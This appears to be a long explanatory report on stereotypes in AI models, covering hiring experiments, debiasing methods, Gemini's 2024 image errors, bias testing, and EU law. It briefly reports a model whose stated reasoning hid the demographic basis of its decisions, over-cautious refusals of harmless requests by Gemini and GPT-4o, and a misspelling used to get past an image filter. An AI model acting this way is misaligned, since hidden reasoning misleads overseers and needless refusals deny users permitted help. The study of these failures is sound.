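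The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B went from a gap of 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the scenarios the gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black or female applicants. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page, so those passages do not seem to be the main cause.

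Asking the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the gap seen with Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronoun changed, yet its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer would not have found the bias by reading the explanations.

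For the internal remedy, the researchers compared a model's average activations on invented texts about Black and White people, and on texts about women and men. The difference between two averages gives a direction u. While the model is reading a résumé, the program changes each activation v to

v' = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about Black people average 3 along u and texts about White people average 1, every applicant gets 2. Setting the value to 0, as the method for word vectors does, severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, probably because 0 was far from anything they normally compute.

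Editing the activations reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, although the researchers had derived the direction from texts without such clues. The costs varied from one model to another:

| Model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Applicants accepted under the realistic prompt |
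|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Correcting bias cannot fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Closing the model's 12-point racial gap by raising White applicants to the rate of Black applicants would add only 6 points to the average, which rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards all applicants. This is fair to them, but an employer with room for only half of them would not expect it.

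The success of this edit is consistent with the failure with word vectors, because the researchers measured different things. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether a program could still recover gender from the vectors, whereas Karvonen and Marks tested whether decisions still depended on it. A model can retain information about race in its activations without using it to choose whom to interview.

Other internal edits have worked less well. Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved racial bias in two small models, but their edit transferred poorly to prompts with a different layout. Cruder edits can make the output incoherent. In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a model completed "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The paper counts this nonsensical output as a successful mitigation because it is less stereotyped.

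Two later studies looked again for the original hiring gaps, but neither repeated the activation edit, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from four open models from 2024 and 2025. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reused 20 of the résumés with Gemma and Llama models and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although the models' internal measure of expertise did differ. A sample that small could easily miss a gap of a few points. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026) found no significant effect of demographic cues on the scores or rankings of two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the cues altered Luna's shortlists about as much as running the same test twice did, and altered Sol's even less. The paper notes that random variation of that size can hide a real bias.

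### Training the model to answer differently

Developers can discourage stereotypes during post-training in three main ways. They can write example answers that treat matched requests alike. They can have raters mark down stereotyped answers. Or they can write principles, such as a rule against judging people by their origin, and have a model criticise and compare answers according to them. They then train on the model's choices, an approach Anthropic calls constitutional AI.

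These methods change behaviour, though not always in the way a developer would choose. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, using invented applicants for 177 American occupations and explicitly stating each applicant's gender, race and disability. Judging from their figures, the base models selected women about 3% more often than otherwise identical men, and the post-trained versions about 13% more often. Black applicants' advantage over White applicants rose from about 2% to 10%. Disabled applicants were already at a disadvantage in the base models, and post-training increased it.

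Most of this increase may have come from the models starting to use everything in the profile, which would make it less troubling. The base models hardly responded to the applicants' qualifications, so they had little basis for preferring anyone. Post-training multiplied the weight of qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5 and the weight of gender and race by about 5. The profiles also stated each applicant's race explicitly, which real applications seldom do.

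To find out why disabled applicants fared worse, Wang and colleagues examined the data used to post-train OLMo 3. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Text advocating equality was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea that post-training helps the groups defended in its examples, but three groups are too few to establish it, and the researchers did not retrain the model with different examples. If the idea is right, developers should not expect examples that mostly concern Black Americans to reduce bias against Roma people.

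A September 2026 study gives a more mixed picture. In the hiring regressions of *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a negative coefficient means that a model favoured a group less than otherwise similar applicants:

| Model | Black, base → post-trained | Female, base → post-trained | Over 40, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.07 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.04 | −0.01 → −0.02 |
| Granite 4 | −0.06 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → −0.10 |
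| Ernie 4.5 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.00 → −0.02 |
| Falcon H1 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.05 | −0.04 → −0.02 |

Post-training removed a penalty for Black applicants in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, and a small advantage for Black and female applicants in Ernie 4.5. It also gave Granite 4 a new bias against people over 40. The companies used different training recipes, so knowing only that a model was post-trained isn't enough to predict the result. Neither study separates the effect of written principles from the effect of examples and ratings.

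As OLMo 3's stories showed, post-training can also raise the overall share of women without removing the stereotypes about particular jobs.

### Asking the model to be fair

An instruction costs almost nothing and needs no access to the model's weights, so it is the remedy deployers try most easily. Its wording matters. Le Jeune and colleagues had their 23 models write stories from 3,555 prompts, with and without an added sentence, and counted the associations that at least two models produced:

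| Added sentence | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Write with a focus on fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Do not propagate or rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The ban on stereotypes clearly reduced the total number of associations, by 17%. Harmful associations fell by 14%, but that drop was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The ban therefore seems to have reduced associations in general, including harmless ones, rather than harmful ones in particular. Thirty harmful associations disappeared and 17 new ones appeared, though some turnover of this kind is random.

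The study's main text describes the unsuccessful sentence as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the wording in the appendix mentions only fairness and objectivity. The comparison therefore shows that a vague appeal to fairness had no measurable effect, but it does not test a request for inclusive characters. "Do not rely on stereotypes" worked better, probably because it names a specific fault that the model can check its draft for, while almost any story about a secretary can pass as fair.

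Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a subtler failure. They wrote 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, each in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender. A ninth version gave neither, which showed what the model would decide if it really did not know. For each version they measured how far the log-odds of "yes" were from that blind answer:

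| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

All three instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from the blind ones, which the models gave without information about race. Both can happen because the instructions tended to make the models answer "yes" more often for everybody, so two applicants can be treated equally but differently from how a blind model would have treated either of them. The log-odds somewhat exaggerate the practical effect, since a large shift in an answer that was already nearly certain may not change the decision.

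More elaborate prompts can do better. Ullasci and colleagues had one model answer, a second criticise any inference that rested on stereotypes, and a third revise the answer. This reduced the bias ratings for African American English in all three models they tested. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a single prompt was effective when it told the model to check step by step whether grammar or dialect had influenced it. The chain needs three calls instead of one. The results are encouraging but far from settled, because the ratings came from another language model.

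### Hiding the information

A model's answer cannot depend on a person's race or gender if the question contains no sign of them, such as a name. Christian and Mazor gave each of their two models a tool for sending a censored version of the question to a fresh copy of itself and reading the copy's answer. But the models did not censor reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases, and in a third of those it left in a "he" or "she". A deployer would do better to remove the information with ordinary software before the model sees the question.

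*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared removing names from Japanese résumés with instructing the model to ignore them. The researchers converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, put 12 women's and 12 men's names on each, and had five models score them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard the name and gender reduced this gap by about a quarter in GPT-4o and a fifth in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gap grew in Llama 3.3 70B. Overall, the researchers found no meaningful reduction from the instruction. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap.

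The placeholder triggered GPT-4o's own safety filter, and the model refused to answer 42% of the time. If the researchers had looked only at the scores it did give, they might have concluded that the method had no drawbacks.

Removing names from résumés leaves other clues to ethnicity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested how well models could guess ethnicity from résumés without names. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each group equal weight, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.88 when the résumé listed the applicant's languages and 0.11 when it did not. With languages listed, it recognised the Chinese, Malay and Tamil groups in at least 98% of cases. An employer could delete the languages too, but this can remove a relevant qualification, such as speaking Tamil for a receptionist in a hospital with Tamil patients.

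### Gemini's historical pictures

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people with the Imagen 2 model. On 21 February, examples of racially inaccurate pictures spread on social media. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, one user had asked for "a 1943 German Solidier", deliberately misspelled to get past the filter against Nazi images. Gemini drew Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms. Other users posted pictures of the Pope and the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* also mentions Viking warriors.

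Users also complained that Gemini appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Many critics concluded from the two complaints that Google had a political aim. Elon Musk was among those who called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024).

Google acknowledged the inaccuracies on the day the pictures spread and promised to fix them immediately, but it did not manage to. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024) reports that on 22 February the company temporarily stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

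The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google Search, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. He wrote that someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. The tuning accounts for the soldiers, and the excessive caution for at least some of the refusals. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

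This explanation fits the pictures well without requiring a political motive for the errors. But Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model itself or added words to users' requests, so outsiders could not check the explanation.

In August 2024, after about six months, Google announced that the feature would return with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying users who wrote in English. A Google director quoted by Quartz mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. NBC Los Angeles reported that the new version did not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. None of this established how often it still drew false historical scenes. In Balestri's later test, newer Google and OpenAI models drew almost only white people, which suggests that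 developers had not found a stable balance.

### Why every request cannot get the same correction

Adding a random ethnicity to every image request can make the results more varied, but it causes errors when the request already implies an ethnicity. "A doctor" doesn't specify gender or ethnicity, while "a German soldier in 1943" largely implies both. If a system chose among four ethnic groups with equal probability, it would draw a suitably varied set of doctors, but three quarters of its Maasai warriors would have the wrong ethnicity.

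Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this cost with 756 groups of participants in historical events. They used Wikipedia to establish which races and genders took part, and a program to classify the faces in the generated pictures. The table gives the racial results for DALL-E 3, where the accuracy is the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly included or correctly left out:

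| Request | Accuracy | Racial groups beyond the historical number, per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

Even the plain requests produced many errors, some of which may be misreadings by the face classifier. Asking for diversity made the pictures less accurate, but supplying the historical facts raised accuracy by more than the request for diversity had lowered it. The gender results are less dependable because Wan and colleagues print the same four figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion under one of the instructions, which looks like a copying error.

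Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested image generators for both too little diversity and too much. Of their 60 prompts, 20 left the person's gender and ethnicity open, such as "farmer", and 40 implied a gender or ethnicity, such as "pope" or "samurai". Most generators followed the specific prompts but drew too narrow a range of people for the open ones. Adobe's Firefly drew the widest range, but altered specific requests more often than the others.

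The researchers then tried to correct Stable Diffusion 3.5. Randomly changing gender and ethnicity made its images more varied but less accurate. The best method used a language model to decide which characteristics a request left open, then rewrite the request to specify them. This produced more varied and more accurate images than the uncorrected generator, so variety and accuracy do not always conflict.

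This approach shifts the problem to the language model, which has to classify popes as male without doing the same for chief executives. People can also disagree about which prompts have a fixed gender or ethnicity. For example, the benchmark includes "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed ethnicity, which is hard to defend.

Methods that work inside the generator face the same limit. *FairImagen* (2025) reports that its debiasing method made pictures more diverse, but stronger settings also changed the background and style. For some historical prompts, the pictures showed more women than was accurate.

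### Which corrections survive a change of task or language

A correction can do harm outside the setting it was built for. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) discusses DebiasCLIP, a version of the image-search model CLIP that researchers had trained to ignore gender. On one collection of photographs from colonial contexts, DebiasCLIP found pictures of women less accurately than the unmodified model did. The usual fairness benchmarks consist of modern photographs, so a developer who relied on them could have seen only an improvement.

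Withholding irrelevant information seems the most likely of these methods to work on a new task, because it does not rely on the model to ignore that information. This is why removing names worked in Japanese. The method fails when a dialect, a college or a list of languages reveals the same information, and it cannot help when the model invents the person in a story or picture.

Karvonen and Marks's version of activation editing worked on real résumés as well as invented texts, and when colleges rather than names signalled a candidate's group. But they tested it only in American hiring, comparing Black with White candidates and men with women. Extending it to other groups would require finding the right direction in the model's activations for each one, and it is unclear whether a direction derived from English text would work in Arabic.

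Changes to the training data and to post-training have the broadest effects because they alter the model for every user, but this also makes them the hardest to target at a specific bias. They can correct the gender balance of a story while leaving the bias against speakers of some dialects in place. They are particularly weak across languages, because English-only examples and raters will not correct stereotypes that appear only in other languages.

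Telling a model in general terms to be fair has the weakest record. This looked effective in short hiring prompts but failed when the prompts became realistic, and a deployer cannot tell in advance which added detail will make it fail. Subtracting a gender direction from word vectors improved little beyond the measure used to judge success. Specifically banning stereotypes, using a second model to critique the first one's output, and rewriting a request to fit its context are all more promising, but the evidence for each comes from one or two studies.

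None of these experiments separately measured how well a remedy works on French stereotypes about Algerian or Roma people. Google could test several of the remedies on the August 2026 searches by running each search hundreds of times with and without the remedy. It could then repeat the test with nationalities and languages that its engineers had not used to design the remedy.

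## What a duty to remove bias requires, and of whom

A developer that removes a stereotype has to replace it with something, and people disagree about what that should be. Suppose a user asks an image generator for pictures of 100 chief executives without specifying a country, period or purpose. Suppose also that women hold 30% of all chief executive posts in the user's country and 10% of those at its largest companies, and that the generator would show 5 women if the developer did nothing.

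### Four targets for one request

The developer could match present statistics and draw 30 women. The pictures would be accurate, outsiders could check them against official figures, and the developer would not have to decide how the world ought to be. It would still have to choose which population to match, since the figure for the largest companies is 10. For ethnicity there may be no figure to match, because some countries, including France, do not ask about it in their census.

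The main objection is that accurately copying an unequal labour market can help keep it unequal. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments, people who had seen pictures of mostly men in an unfamiliar job were less willing to choose a woman for it. A model that is accurate across many pictures also won't necessarily show each user a varied set. If every picture has a 30% chance of showing a woman, 24% of users who ask for four pictures will see only men.

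An even split, with 50 women in 100 pictures, avoids suggesting that the job belongs to men. Its supporters can say that the user asked for chief executives, not a survey of them, and that a girl looking at the pictures should be able to imagine herself in the job. But readers who see equal numbers everywhere may conclude that women no longer face obstacles. The rule is also hard to extend to ethnicity. Dividing 100 pictures equally among ten ethnic groups would give 10 pictures to a group that makes up 1% of the population, and the result would depend on who drew up the list of groups.

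A model that varied its pictures with the context would show nearly all men in a 1950s boardroom, equal numbers of men and women in a careers brochure, and 30 women to an economist who wants a representative sample. This approach would also have prevented Gemini's historical errors. But a request without context gives almost no indication of its purpose, so the model has to guess. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a model meets a target that changes with each request.

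Finally, the developer could leave the learned frequencies alone and draw 5 women. Any correction imposes one company's values on users in many countries, some corrections have caused embarrassing errors, and a user who wants more women can ask for them. But the learned frequencies are not a neutral record of the world, which weakens this argument. They also reflect the habits of caption writers and the developer's own filters and sampling settings, so a developer that does nothing keeps the effects of its earlier choices.

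Context is the best guide, but when a request supplies none, the developer can let the user choose. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender. Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image generator could likewise offer a mixed set of pictures and a set that matches current statistics. The developer still needs a default for when a program requests the pictures and nobody is there to choose. A mixed set seems the least harmful default for a request without context, but that is a value judgement, and users can dispute it only if the developer publishes it.

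### When identical treatment is the error

Wang and colleagues also explain why all four targets can seem reasonable. They call a task descriptive if it has a factual answer and normative if the answer depends on stated values. In a correlation task, the prompt does not specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The request for chief executives is a correlation task, so facts alone cannot determine the right output.

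Most fairness tests avoid this problem by assuming that a model should treat all groups identically. Of the 37 benchmarks for language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 32 rewarded identical treatment. A model trained to score well on them might learn to deny real differences and say, for example, that women and men are equally common among chief executives. The researchers give two real examples. Claude said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

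They use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to recognise a relevant difference between groups, and wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to measure it. Half of the questions in each set call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. In one question, a clothing shop bans headwear and the model has to choose which item the shop may forbid an interviewee to wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The right answer is the baseball cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

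The two scores are

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + F),

where N is the number of questions that call for different treatment, A is how many of these the model gets right, and F is how often it picks out a group when it should treat both alike. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is a right one, has a difference awareness of 1,000 / 1,000 = 1. Its contextual awareness is only 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.5, because it also sees differences where none should matter. Random guessing gives about one third on both scores.

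The researchers tested ten models from five families in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, BBQ and DiscrimEval, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new score. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers added four published "debiasing" instructions to the prompts of three larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged the models to distinguish between groups also led them to do so where the differences should not have mattered.

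The factual half of this evidence is more persuasive. The normative questions include whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans as management analysts, and someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the answer key. Wang and colleagues accept that people will dispute these values and advise against averaging scores across the eight sets. As a guide to when groups should be treated differently, they suggest the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged most. This principle works better for jobs and loans than for pictures, where it is often unclear which portrayal would benefit anyone.

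*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) offers a different explanation for the low scores. It proposes that models often have information about the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. The researchers had models identify any difference that mattered before deciding. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision directly. The improvement fits their explanation, although breaking a question into steps also helps models with many other tasks. If the explanation is right, a developer could correct some of these errors without teaching the model any new facts.

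### Why "remove" cannot be literal

No finite number of tests can show that a model is free of stereotypes. If a model gives a stereotyped answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that runs 10,000 tests and finds no stereotyped answer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%, but a rate just under that would still produce almost 300,000 stereotyped answers in a billion requests. The 0.03% limit also applies only to requests like the ones the developer tested.

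The sentence "I am alone with a..." has 40,000 versions if it is tested with 200 nationalities, 50 languages and the four combinations of the two people's genders. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 clean answers for each version, or 12 million in total. A large company could run that many tests for one sentence, but not for every sentence its users might type. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same general point about tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

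Targets can also conflict in ways that better technology will not resolve. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants hold the engineering licence that a job requires. A tool that makes no mistakes selects 50 men and 30 women, so the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, anything below 80% is a warning sign. To reach 80%, the tool would have to accept 10 women without the licence or reject 13 men who have it. Helping more women obtain the licence may be a better remedy, but developers cannot do that by changing the model.

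A developer can completely remove a narrow, known bias. For example, Google can make sure that an Algerian and an Italian receive the same emergency advice, and anyone can check this by changing the nationality in the prompt. But a developer cannot guarantee that its model contains no stereotypes, and a law that required this would either ban every general-purpose model or go unenforced.

### A duty of result or a duty of care

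Lawyers in France and several other countries distinguish between an obligation to achieve a result and an obligation to take reasonable care. Someone who owes a result is liable for missing it, with few excuses, whereas someone who owes care, as a doctor usually does, is liable only for failing to take reasonable steps. Because nobody can guarantee an unbiased model, many proposals would require developers to take reasonable care. In practice, this means testing the model, reducing the bias they find, disclosing what remains and repairing faults that appear after release.

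*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends evaluations and disclosure rather than fixed outcomes such as the 80% rule, because a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The evaluations would cover different designs and inputs, and the disclosure would cover the context and the supply chain, meaning the companies and components behind a product. People closer to a particular use could then decide what fairness requires there.

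In the Google case, such a duty would have required Google to compare AI Overviews' answers about different nationalities in every available language before users did. Google would also have had to disclose which languages and groups it had not tested, and to repair the Italian answers along with the English ones. For a hiring tool, repair should also include reconsidering the applicants it rejected, because improving the model later does not help someone who has already lost an interview.

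Critics of duties of care argue that they let a company avoid responsibility for the harm itself. A developer could choose a test that its model already passes, publish the score and call this reasonable care. The Algerian man in Lyon would then have to show that the company had been careless, without access to its training data or internal tests. A duty of care can also shift attention from whether a product should be on sale at all to whether the company filled in the right documents.

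These objections are serious when the developer both chooses the tests and judges the results. They are weaker if outsiders set some of the tests and the developer has to justify its decisions when a complainant shows a clear difference in treatment. A regulator could also combine the two kinds of duty by requiring care in general and a specific result for known faults. For example, it could require that changing the nationality in a search not change the emergency advice in more than one answer in 1,000. About 3,000 runs with no change in the advice would be enough to check this for one pair of nationalities in one language.

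### Developer, tool maker or employer

The strongest reason to place the main duty on the developer is that only the developer controls the pretraining data and the original training. A repair by the developer can reach every product built on the model. If employers did this work instead, 10,000 of them would each have to pay for the same tests, and they could not retrain a closed model. The developer also earns money from all of these employers.

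But a developer's own tests can miss faults that depend on how a customer uses the model, such as the racial gaps that appeared when Karvonen and Marks made a hiring prompt more realistic. The employer knows which prompt it uses, which qualifications matter and who applies. It also decides whether to use a model for hiring at all, so it should not escape responsibility by saying the supplier promised a fair tool.

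A separate firm often builds the recruitment software that connects the developer's model to the employer. This firm writes the prompt and serves many employers, so it may be in the best position to test for bias in hiring. If employers agree to share their data, it can combine results from those that individually have too few applicants to detect a gap. A sensible division would make the developer responsible for testing common uses and repairing the model, the software firm for testing its product, and the employer for checking its own decisions and giving applicants a way to challenge them. Each needs information from the others. For example, the software firm needs to know which groups and languages the developer tested, and the developer needs reports of faults so that it can repair them.

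Developers also use contracts to limit their responsibility. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, notes that the company's usage policies prohibited high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's safety, rights or well-being. Such a ban is useful if the developer looks for violations and acts on them; otherwise it mainly shifts the blame to the customer.

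Open-weight models complicate the division of responsibility because anyone can download, run and alter a copy. A developer can release a corrected version but cannot make the owners of existing copies install it. Training a model for another purpose may also change its biases, as the slightly more biased medical models in the French hospital study suggest. It seems fair to hold the original developer responsible for the model it released and for documenting its tests, and to hold anyone who alters the model responsible for the effects of the alteration. It may be hard to tell which of them caused a bias without testing both versions.

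Openness also makes it easier for others to help find and remove bias. Karvonen and Marks could edit a model's activations only because they had the weights, and researchers studying OLMo could trace a stereotype from the data through each stage of training. The developer of a closed model can repair it for everyone overnight, but can introduce a new bias just as quickly, and an employer that tested the model in March may be using a different one in June. The developer should therefore announce changes and keep the old version available long enough for customers to repeat their tests.

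### What developers test

OpenAI's 2024 study is one of the most detailed accounts a company has published of bias in its own chatbot. Eloundou and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT, which can store a user's name, treats its users fairly. They took the opening messages of real conversations and generated answers as if the user had a different name, such as Mary instead of John. A language model then compared the answers. The study covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and 66 common tasks that together made up about a third of users' requests.

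The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. On a random selection of English requests, fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype. This is a net rate, the share of pairs that followed a stereotype minus the share that reversed it, so that random variation does not count as bias. If 0.5% of pairs followed the stereotype and 0.45% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.05%.

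The average does not show differences between tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, and the final versions were 3 to 12 times less biased on the tasks compared.

Small changes in a request could matter as much as the name. "ECE" can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. When a user asked for 5 projects for ECE, the mix of teaching and engineering projects depended on the name. When the request said "some" instead of "5", the mix was the same for both names. A test with only one of these wordings would have been misleading.

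The results for gender are more reliable than those for race, because the language model's ratings of stereotypes agreed closely with people's for gender but less closely for race. Racial stereotypes mostly received lower ratings than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, because the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

The method also cannot find stereotypes about people who are not in the conversation. Alicia could have changed her name many times without revealing that the answer depended on the other person being Algerian. A developer that relied on this test alone could report a very low rate of stereotyping while its model kept warning users about Algerian men.

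OpenAI has continued to use the test in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The GPT-5.5 card includes it. In the GPT-5.6 card, the whole section on bias fits on one page. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, opens with the seven safety points OpenAI considers most important. They include cybersecurity, attempts to bypass safeguards and the monitoring of the model's reasoning, but not stereotypes.

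Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, has a section of about six pages on bias and integrity. It covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the BBQ benchmark, and another of Anthropic's cards lists the same three tests. Only BBQ measures stereotypes about women and ethnic groups, and recent models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can reveal little. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the September card.

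This choice of tests reflects what Anthropic means by bias. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". Treating opposing political views fairly is a reasonable aim, and US federal demands for ideological neutrality give developers another reason to measure it. But a model can describe conservatives and progressives equally well and still portray every carpenter as a man. Customers also cannot tell from the companies' cards whose model stereotypes less, because OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different tests.

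### What developers disclose

Disclosure has worsened by at least one broad measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual comparison of developers, gives an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The average can fall because the index adds companies that are less open or because its questions become harder, so the drop does not mean that every developer disclosed less. The index covers transparency in general, and a company could score well while publishing little about stereotypes.

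Its more specific findings matter more for a duty of care. Developers tend to publish the results of capability and risk evaluations, but they say much less about their methods, involve few outsiders, and make their results hard to reproduce. They also report little about the overlap between training data and test questions, and this omission matters most for public tests such as BBQ.

The index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, publishing a ranking will improve the worst performers more than the leading developers, whose models reach the most people.

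Privacy is sometimes a good reason to withhold data. Outsiders cannot directly reproduce OpenAI's study of names because it used private conversations. But Eloundou and colleagues published how OpenAI's models receive a user's custom instructions, so other researchers can run similar tests with their own prompts. OpenAI could also let independent researchers choose the groups and tasks, run the comparison inside its systems and publish the totals without seeing individual conversations.

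## Developer duties in European Union law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains no general duty to remove stereotypes from a chatbot's answers. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their work, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. From December 2027, companies that make tools for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, will have to look for bias in their data and reduce it. Older equality laws can force an employer or a landlord to treat people alike, but they have little effect on how a model portrays a group.

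The Act treats models and systems separately. Gemini is a model, while AI Overviews and a recruitment tool built on Gemini are systems. A company's duties depend on which it places on the EU market. Companies based outside the EU have the same duties, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

### Records, risks and data

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the European Commission's guidelines set the lower limit for such models at about 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) during training. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give certain information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

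Bias appears only in an annex, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. One item is the provider's methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, "where applicable". Because the duty is to describe methods, a provider that used none could argue that it has nothing to describe. The separate list of information for companies that build on the model omits these methods, so a firm that makes recruitment software has no clear right under Article 53 to learn which groups and languages the developer tested.

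In the public summary, which follows a Commission template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material, but they do not have to describe the associations in the text.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, the Act presumes a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The threshold is a poor guide to stereotyping, since larger models did no better than smaller ones in StereoTales.

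A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A recital helps to interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself.

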